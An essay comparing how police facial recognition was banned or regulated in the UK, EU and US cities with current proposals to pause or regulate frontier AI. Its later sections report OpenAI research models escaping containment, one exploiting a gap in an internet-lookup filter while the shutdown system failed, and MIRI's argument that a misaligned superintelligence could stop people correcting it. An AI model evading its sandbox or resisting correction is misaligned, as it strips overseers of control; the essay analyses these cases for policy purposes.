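Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after it used facial recognition cameras near him on a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the technology unlawful. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges did not say that live scanning was disproportionate in itself. A force could therefore comply with the judgment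 by writing tighter policies and testing the software.

Police did that and then expanded their use of live facial recognition. Wilding and Boffey's *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued guidance telling forces to set the match threshold "with care", but no law specified which threshold or software to use. Their figures for England and Wales are in the first two rows below. The London figures come from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* and Statewatch's *England* (2026).

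| Period | Area | Deployments | Faces scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | England and Wales | 63 | Less than half the 2024 total |
| 2024 | England and Wales | At least 256 | Nearly 4.7 million |
| 2025 (part of the year) | London | No total given | More than 3.5 million |
| January to April 2026 | London | No total given | 1.7 million |

If London's Metropolitan Police kept up its early 2026 pace all year, it would scan about 5.1 million faces, more than all forces in England and Wales combined scanned in 2024. That total would include repeat scans of the same people, such as commuters who walk past the cameras many times.

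Live scanning has spread to other forces. When Wilding and Boffey wrote in 2025, eight of the UK's 48 forces were known to have used it. By June 2026, Statewatch listed 14 in England and Wales, at least four of which had started in the previous six months. The Home Office, the interior ministry, had provided ten vans and promised 40 more. Police also searched stored photographs more often, running 252,798 facial recognition searches on the Police National Database in 2024, up 82 percent in a year. Over two years, they also ran more than a thousand searches on photographs people had supplied for passports.

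Police now use the technology in more ways, as well as more often. In 2025 the Met scaled back a plan for fixed cameras across London's West End and tried them in Croydon, south London, instead. Lindsey Chiswick, its director of intelligence, said the force took "really quite small steps" and reviewed each one. In May 2026 it used live scanning as part of policing a protest for the first time. The following month, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported that the West End was getting its cameras after all. Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group that opposes the practice, described how in November the Met began letting 100 officers scan people's faces with handheld devices without their consent. The devices search about a million custody photographs.

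A careful regulator would recommend expanding in small steps with a review after each, but a slippery slope can look the same. One way to tell them apart is to check whether a bad result ever stops the next step. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the Croydon cameras scanned almost half a million faces in six months and led to 173 arrests. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a separate trial by the rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000 and produced no arrests directly from the technology. The Croydon results are a fair reason to continue on high streets with many wanted people, but the rail results are a reason to stop at stations, or at least to change the method. London's overall expansion continued after the rail trial.

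But the entrenchment prediction has so far failed on safeguards. According to South East Londoner, false alerts fell from 87.5 percent of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The Met now uses a threshold at which independent testing found no significant racial or gender bias. In one year's report, however, eight in ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and that it would keep the matter under review, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Court of Appeal deserves some of the credit for the testing, because it faulted South Wales Police for not looking into bias.

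The court rulings only partly fit Edelman's theory. The Met has since won a judicial review of its own policy, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported that the judges had found "clear, precise and effective safeguards" in it. The written policy decided both cases, since Bridges won because a force's policy was too loose and the Met won because its policy was tight enough. This gives police forces a strong incentive to produce good documents. But judges who read a policy closely and strike down a bad one are not simply accepting that having a written policy is enough. Neither case established how often officers follow the policy on the street.

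After the victory, the Met's Commissioner, Mark Rowley, gave the clearest example of a user lobbying to keep a tool. He urged ministers and Parliament to "enable, rather than over-regulate" the technology and said the question was no longer whether to use it but "why we would choose not to". In June he said policing would "fail" if it could not keep pace with criminals through technology, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). He could point to 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, evidence that no police chief could have offered Parliament in 2016.

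Local opposition has had mixed results. English councils don't control the police, so they can only ask them to stop using facial recognition. Newham's councillors voted unanimously in 2023 to suspend live scanning until better safeguards existed, but the Met and the Home Office ignored them. Islington's councillors voted for a suspension in July 2024, and the Met had made no deployments there in 2025 as of South East Londoner's report. Several English councils have deployed the cameras themselves while asking for more regulation (Peters, 2026, *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*).

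The government is now preparing a statute. It consulted between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its plans on November 4. The plans would require police to scan only where they believe wanted people could be present, make independent testing for bias compulsory, and create a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The same announcement mentioned £11 million to triple the number of vans. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the framework is also meant to support "adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies".

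The government has not yet put the bill before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also watched recent deployments and seen that practices differed between forces.

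Britain therefore confirms the predictions about growth and wider purposes, but it is a poor test of whether rules caused them, because most of the growth came before any dedicated law. Friedman, who wants legislators to authorize a technology before police use it, could cite Britain as a warning against letting police use it first. Parliament will be voting on a technology that police already own, use weekly and defend in public. The final act will be a better test. If it permits everything police were doing in 2026, existing use will have determined the rules. If it makes police give something up, such as fixed cameras or scanning at protests, the claim that nobody can reverse established use will look weaker.

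### The European Union's prohibition with exceptions

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places by default. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has three groups of exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a national law allowing these uses. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first if they request approval within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searches of photographs after the event.

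Hartzog sees in the Act some of the same features that he thinks push American law towards mass surveillance. In his view, three lawful purposes are enough to justify buying the cameras, and once the cameras are in place, a fourth will be added. The Act does make this expansion harder to hide, because a government that wants live scanning has to get a law through its own parliament.

Member states have taken different approaches. Police had used live facial recognition at Prague's airport since 2018 but switched it off in 2025, which European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, credited to the Act. The system could still be removed after seven years of use. Sweden's government proposed a law in 2025 to let its police use the exceptions.

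Hungary is the most worrying case, and it did not really use the exceptions. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed any petty offence, including attending a banned march. Attending a march is far less serious than the crimes on the Act's list. Whether the Act forbids the searches depends partly on timing, because it prohibits only "real-time" identification, which includes short delays but not a search of footage days later. A government can therefore obey the ban on live scanning and still identify a crowd of demonstrators. The prospect of a fine in the post may deter people from marching as effectively as the prospect of being stopped by police at the march.

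### What San Diego removed, and how

On November 16, 2026, San Diego's council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to stop using 500 streetlight cameras fitted with automated licence plate readers. The city had approved the cameras under a surveillance oversight ordinance, and police used them heavily. Although they were not facial recognition cameras, their removal is the best recent evidence that such approval can be undone.

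The council had authorized the system in 2023 and renewed its support several times, most recently in June 2026, but support then fell quickly. In October, Stephen Whitburn, a council member who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, said too many residents feared that immigration agents were using them, and a committee voted to end the contract with the supplier, Flock Safety. Mayor Todd Gloria still said that month that limiting the readers would make "life easier for criminals". On November 12, news broke that police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, another supporter on the council, withdrew his backing the same day.

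The council acted through the annual review that the city's Trust Ordinance requires, in which members can cancel or change their authorization of any surveillance technology. The review was due in December, but the council president brought it forward, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a public radio article reposted by PANA, a group that had campaigned against the cameras. Gloria gave up his veto and said that "safeguards alone are not enough". Hindmon and Rusch's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (2026) confirms that the decision covered both the cameras and the plate readers.

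By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down, and by Friday Flock had disconnected its services. The hardware supplier agreed to remove the cameras at no charge to the city, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted newspaper article. Police kept the data they had already saved as evidence.

San Diego had done something similar about a decade ago, when it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, which its sustainability department had promoted as a way to study traffic and parking. Police realized more than a year later that 3,000 of the lights could record video, and in 2018 they began using them to investigate crimes. The network's purpose had widened after it was installed. Residents objected, and by late summer 2020 the whole network had been shut off despite the money already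 committed.

The council approved a new system three years after the 2020 removal, but the opposition lasted. The TRUST SD Coalition, an alliance of civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups, formed during the first fight and helped win the second. Theories of entrenchment tend to focus on a tool's users and leave out its opponents, who can also become organized and experienced. An annual review helps opponents by giving them a vote to prepare for each year.

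How much credit the ordinance deserves is less certain, because other places dropped plate readers in the same weeks. Ventura, also in California, voted 5 to 2 to end its contract for 23 Flock cameras, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), and police in Plymouth unplugged theirs after a council vote, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). A national backlash over immigration enforcement, along with a local scandal, might have ended San Diego's use of the cameras without any annual review. The scandal also had to become public. Facial recognition searches on a detective's computer are harder for residents to notice and question than cameras on lampposts.

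### How often councils refuse

If councils approve almost everything that police ask for, oversight ordinances may be making surveillance tools look legitimate with little scrutiny, which would be symbolic compliance of the kind Edelman described. Supporters of the ordinances should be able to answer with a refusal rate, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable national one. Cities publish the policies they approve but rarely list the requests that police dropped after a hostile meeting or never made because they expected to lose.

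A refusal rate would also be easy to misread. San Diego's council voted for its plate readers at least three times and against them once, an approval rate of at least 75 percent for a system that no longer exists. A high approval rate could mean that councillors approve whatever police request, or that police have learned to request only what councillors will accept. The rate is now even less informative in San Francisco, because under Proposition E a new tool stays in use if the supervisors do nothing.

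It would be more useful to know how often a council's questions changed a request and how many tools cities stopped using after annual reviews. Urbana, Illinois, whose ordinance dates only from August 2026, could record both from the start, along with every request its police withdraw.

### Bans are reversible too

Bans can be undone too, though their supporters sometimes write as if only rules can weaken over time. Virginia repealed its ban after about a year and New Orleans after about a year and a half, and California let a statewide ban expire. Most local bans have survived. A little over 20 are still in force, and the known repeals make up less than a tenth of the total.

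Bans may last for some of the same reasons that permitted tools do. Changing either takes a majority and somebody willing to spend time on it, and legislators have other priorities. If every policy tends to stay in place, a city's first decision matters a lot either way. That supports a ban only if wrongly allowing the technology does more damage, or is harder to correct, than wrongly forbidding it. A city that bans facial recognition too hastily can buy it later, probably in a better version, though some crimes may go unsolved in the meantime. Cities can also switch off a system they permitted too hastily, as San Diego did with its cameras, but that doesn't undo earlier harm, such as the six months Kimberlee Williams lost.

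Virginia's legislators let the permission for police facial recognition lapse when hardly anyone was using it. Many more agencies used licence plate readers, and when a survey found widespread violations, the state's crime commission proposed stiffer penalties rather than removing the readers. A technology probably becomes entrenched more because people use it and come to rely on it than because the law permits it. If so, rules that keep use rare, like Detroit's, may entrench it very little.

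### Why the comparison is hard

It is hard to tell whether rules entrench facial recognition by comparing places that regulated it with places that banned it, because they already differed beforehand. San Francisco's police had stopped testing the technology before the city banned it, and Boston's police told the council they didn't use it. New Orleans police had been using it in secret and had a high murder rate to bring down. If use later grew more in New Orleans than in Boston, the rules might not have caused the difference.

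Economists sometimes get around this problem by comparing places where a measure barely passed with places where it barely failed, on the theory that the two groups are otherwise much alike. Few votes on facial recognition bans have been close enough for this. San Francisco, Minneapolis and Virginia all passed their bans by wide margins.

Differences in record-keeping also make it hard to tell how rules affect use. Rules often require a log, so recorded use can rise in the first year even if actual use doesn't. A ban usually removes any existing log. Required reports can also be incomplete, as they were in New Orleans. Britain has some of the best figures on live scanning, largely because its police forces publish their deployments, so use may seem to be growing faster there than in countries that publish nothing.

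Licence plate readers could give researchers a larger sample than facial recognition does. Thousands of American agencies have them, residents can see them, and councils are now voting on whether to keep them. For each city, a researcher could record how much it had spent, how long police had used the cameras, whether the law required an annual review and whether there had been a scandal, then test which of these predicted the vote. If cities that had spent more and used the cameras longer were more likely to keep them after similar scandals, sunk costs and habit would look like real obstacles to removal. If cities with annual reviews removed their cameras more often than cities with no rules, at least one kind of rule would make a technology easier to remove.

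## The dispute over pausing or regulating frontier AI

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay on November 30, 2026, asking for limits on how fast companies like theirs may build more capable AI. VandeHei and Allen point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that most businesses fight such limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar appeal eleven weeks earlier, but no new law had followed.

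Some people want governments to forbid the most powerful AI until scientists know how to control it. Amodei wants development to continue, but more slowly and under mandatory checks. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, says companies that are worried can slow down without a new law.

### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Signers included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not cover existing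 AI, and it does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. Several facial recognition moratoria have the same gap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has made the best-known argument for a halt. Developers train a model until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its goals into it directly, and nobody can yet check whether the goals behind that behaviour would still be acceptable in a system much more capable than its makers. Engineers usually make dangerous products safer by learning from accidents, but MIRI's researchers think a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it, so there might be no second attempt. If they are right, a rule that makes companies report incidents and improve would come too late to prevent the worst one.

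In November 2025 MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used to train a model, ban research towards superintelligence and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants a treaty, which would halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

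In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they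 could without losing.

Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A country with a modest lead might be able to slow down for a year by itself, but it couldn't do so for ten. Nobody has good evidence on whether the research would take one year or ten, because nobody has yet succeeded or failed at making a superintelligent system safe.

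The US lead over China may also depend on what American companies do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

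The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues take pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, create AI above a certain level of capability. The tools might include better tests of what a model can do and ways to check that a rival has stopped a training run.

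Someone who wants a long halt and someone who wants only the option of a short one could both sign that request. A treaty like MIRI's would need the same tools, because neither government would trust the other's word.

### Amodei's plan

In his November essay, Amodei develops the general idea into a five-part outline for legislation. The table shows what each part would require, based on the passages Lifland quotes and on Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

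| Part | What it would require | Procedure or halt |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A company assesses a new frontier model whenever it starts training it or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents | Procedure |
| Outside testing | Government agencies, or organizations they license, test each frontier model, and the government may block one that poses an unacceptable risk | Procedure, with power to impose a halt |
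| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check that safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes | Procedure |
| Speed limit | A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones | Halt with an end date, on one use |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that reach certain capabilities until safety and security have caught up | Halt with a condition |

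Amodei rejects a general pause, though his plan contains several small ones. A company could comply with the assessments and the evaluators without stopping work, but the waiting period and the power to block a model would force it to stop some of its work.

The assessments would start before a model goes on sale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as one that customers use. The outside tests would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among other threats to national security. Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks.

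Blocking a model is the hardest part to do fairly. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is immature. In October Politico obtained a draft bill written by Anthropic. It would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's frontier AI law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These thresholds define how much harm counts, but not how to estimate the chance that a particular model will cause it.

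The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already do this in small ways, for instance by having models write code that filters training data. But a model could also build its successor, which would build the next, without any person understanding the result. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of that and that no company should allow it. His waiting period would give people time to study each new model before companies used it for AI research. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As Amodei describes it, the rule restricts only the model's use in that research, so a company could sell the model in the meantime.

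In September, Amodei considered two methods for the final part. One would limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. The other, which he now prefers, would block models that reached set capabilities without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, he prefers it because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of only slowing them down. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. An inspector could check compliance with those limits by measuring how much computing power a company used, while capability thresholds would again require the same contested judgements about risk.

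Parekh points out that the government's power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, comes close to requiring a licence to train. An agency could refuse to let a company start training a model.

### How much time a waiting period buys

In the autumn, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared frontier AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He said that the driver needed to stop, but Amodei wanted to slow to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) decided that 50 had been too generous and changed it to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

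Anthropic's own first step disappointed Häggström most. The company will wait 14 days before it uses any frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, and six such waits would total 84 days.

Research continues during the waiting periods, so the total delay isn't simply the sum of the waits. A company that can't yet use its newest model keeps working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Each new model then arrives a little late, and the delays build up over several generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

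Lifland similarly estimates that if companies applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later and the automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. Both analyses use the same group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes the results as medians with high uncertainty.

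If these estimates are roughly right, the proposed wait would delay superintelligence by much less than the year or two Amodei had in mind. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, each day of a 60-day wait delayed it by about 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, since the delay per day of waiting was greater with a 14-day wait than with a 60-day one. The agency in Amodei's plan could order a wait that long, and it could also gain time by blocking a model. But the 60 to 90 days in his proposal are better understood as time to inspect each model than as a way to postpone superintelligence for long.

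### Sacks's case against both

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are seeking rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't. He wrote that risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. They would be a much greater burden on a firm that makes many small custom models for business customers.

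In October, Sacks had made a more specific objection to Anthropic's draft bill. The bill treated a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and Sacks said this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His worry is reasonable because the threshold is fixed, and as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed it, even if their models are far from the best.

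Legislators can deal with much of this by raising the threshold over time or by exempting smaller companies. California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But exemptions could leave some risky models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify until few safeguards are left.

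The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A startup might struggle to pay for evaluators, but the waiting period would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities.

Sacks had made a different argument in September, after Amodei's first essay. If Anthropic and OpenAI feared superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest solution was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them not to ask for an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel", or for an approval process that replaced product liability. He thought lawsuits and market pressure already gave the companies reason to be careful. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic"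 (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Amodei concedes part of this in his November essay. He writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But he thinks liability isn't enough. A court can make a company pay for ordinary damage, and that prospect may make the company careful. The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, and it disappears if the harm would leave no court to hear the case.

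The European Union will rely more on liability from December 9, 2026, when its rules begin treating standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable without proof of negligence. The EU has also kept its AI regulation.

Amodei's main objection to companies simply stopping is that one defector could put everybody at risk, however careful the others were. The companies' conduct in 2026 gives some indication of how much they will restrain themselves voluntarily.

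### When companies stopped themselves

Under a policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That reasoning supports Amodei's call for a law that binds everyone. The reversal also shows that a voluntary promise to pause may be worth little, because Anthropic changed its promise when competition made it harder to keep.

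OpenAI did pause twice. On August 18 it announced a halt of about two weeks to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the halt to an unreleased model that had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the halt to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

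The August halt applied to training and did not keep Astra off the market for long. By September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so heavy, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Chief executive Sam Altman had just told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though an agreement looked difficult.

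On September 20, thirty-three days after OpenAI announced the first halt, another research model escaped containment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model found a gap in the filter meant to stop it from looking up internet addresses, and that OpenAI's system for shutting it down failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

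Stricter requirements followed the second pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's goal was for these documents to become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further controls. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

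These changes address the failures that led to the September pause, so pausing seems to have done some good. But both pauses were short and came after a model had escaped, and the first pause didn't prevent the second escape. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Amodei says Anthropic's latest delay, which did not follow an accident, postpones training of its next model from November to January so the company can improve its security and alignment work. Other research continues during the six-week postponement. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic maintained it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

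On September 29, the leading developers also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei says it encourages embedded evaluators across the industry. In OpenAI's November essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further by proposing shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with each increase depending on proven safeguards. Parekh points out that their proposal gives government no role and has no means of enforcement. It would therefore fail if one company decided not to take part, which is the situation Amodei worries about.

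### What the law can stop

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and Illinois have. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The table covers the two best-known state laws and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
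|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; tell the state about critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect models from theft | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |

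The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this clause and brought the law close to California's.

California's law can enforce a pause indirectly, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If a company's framework promised to stop training under certain conditions, continuing to train under those conditions would be a violation. But the company may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why, so it could drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February. The $1 million fine is also less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company with enough revenue to face the law's heaviest duties.

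Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy across the country and abroad. That is plausible, since Amodei wants to strengthen the California and New York laws and other legislatures may copy them.

The EU has the strongest power of the three, but that power applies only to the European market. Although the Commission could stop Europeans from buying a dangerous model, it couldn't stop an American company from training that model in the United States or using it there to build the next one, which is the stage that worries Amodei and MIRI most.

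A federal law could reach that stage. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. States could act sooner. Amodei says he means his five principles for states too, and he wants any federal law to let them set stricter rules in most areas.

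## What the facial recognition record implies for frontier AI

Bans and rules for police facial recognition succeeded or failed largely for practical reasons, such as whether an officer could get police in the next town to run a search and who kept the log of searches. We might expect similar results for frontier AI where those practical conditions are similar, but the police record could mislead us where they differ.

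| Condition | Police facial recognition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | One department, plus every agency or company that could search for it | Perhaps a dozen developers, in at least two countries |
| Getting the forbidden result elsewhere | An officer emails a neighbouring department | A rival builds a similar model months later |
| Traces of a violation | A few emails, or an entry in another agency's log | Large data centres for training, but little sign of a new algorithm |
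| Who writes the records | Mostly the police | Mostly the companies |
| Use before the law | Rare in San Francisco and Boston, regular in Minneapolis and London | Routine for current models, none for superintelligence |
| Undoing the harm | Police can release people and cities can pay them, but nobody can return lost months | Perhaps impossible |

A dozen developers is a rough figure. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic and 11 other companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks by March 2026. A company without a framework could also build a dangerous model.

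### When somebody else can build it

San Francisco's police got around their city's ban by asking other agencies to run searches. The equivalent in AI would be development moving to another company or country. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, that companies can take costly precautions only while they have a lead. In Decker's view, if the leaders paused, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

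A neighbouring police department already has facial recognition software and can answer an emailed request the same day, whereas a trailing AI company has to build the forbidden model itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts China's models about seven months behind America's.

A paused leader may also stay ahead for longer than that gap suggests. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and that it has less left to learn as it catches up. Suppose the follower had been keeping pace, half of its progress came from the leader, and that half shrank in proportion to the remaining gap. A seven-month lead would then last nearly ten months. That is enough time for a short halt, but not for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

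Partial compliance may also achieve less with AI than with facial recognition. If a ban prevents 90 percent of a city's face searches, it probably prevents about 90 percent of the resulting wrongful arrests. The benefit of stopping nine out of ten AI developers depends on where the danger comes from. If each of the ten independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 40 percent, and stopping nine would reduce it to 5 percent. But if anyone who built superintelligence with today's methods would lose control of it, stopping nine developers would only postpone the disaster until the tenth finished. MIRI's view is close to the second case, which is why it wants a treaty.

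Congress could at least bind every American developer, whereas San Francisco can't bind the police in Daly City. Foreign developers are harder to reach. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident that the other is constrained too, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), identifies two main threats: countries that don't join and secret state projects in countries that do. Treaty members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt a project in other ways, whereas a city has no comparable power over a suburb that runs searches for the city's police.

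Governments have another advantage in regulating AI, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power from a specific supply chain. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this a significant source of leverage. An illegal training run should be much harder to hide than an illegal facial recognition search, for which a detective needs only a photograph and a willing colleague. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, warns that algorithms are harder to control than chips. As algorithms improve, a developer can do more with whatever computing power is outside the controls.

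*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore looks at how inspectors could monitor the research itself. They could track the computing power researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can advance the frontier. If AI models take over the research, however, watching those people will reveal less.

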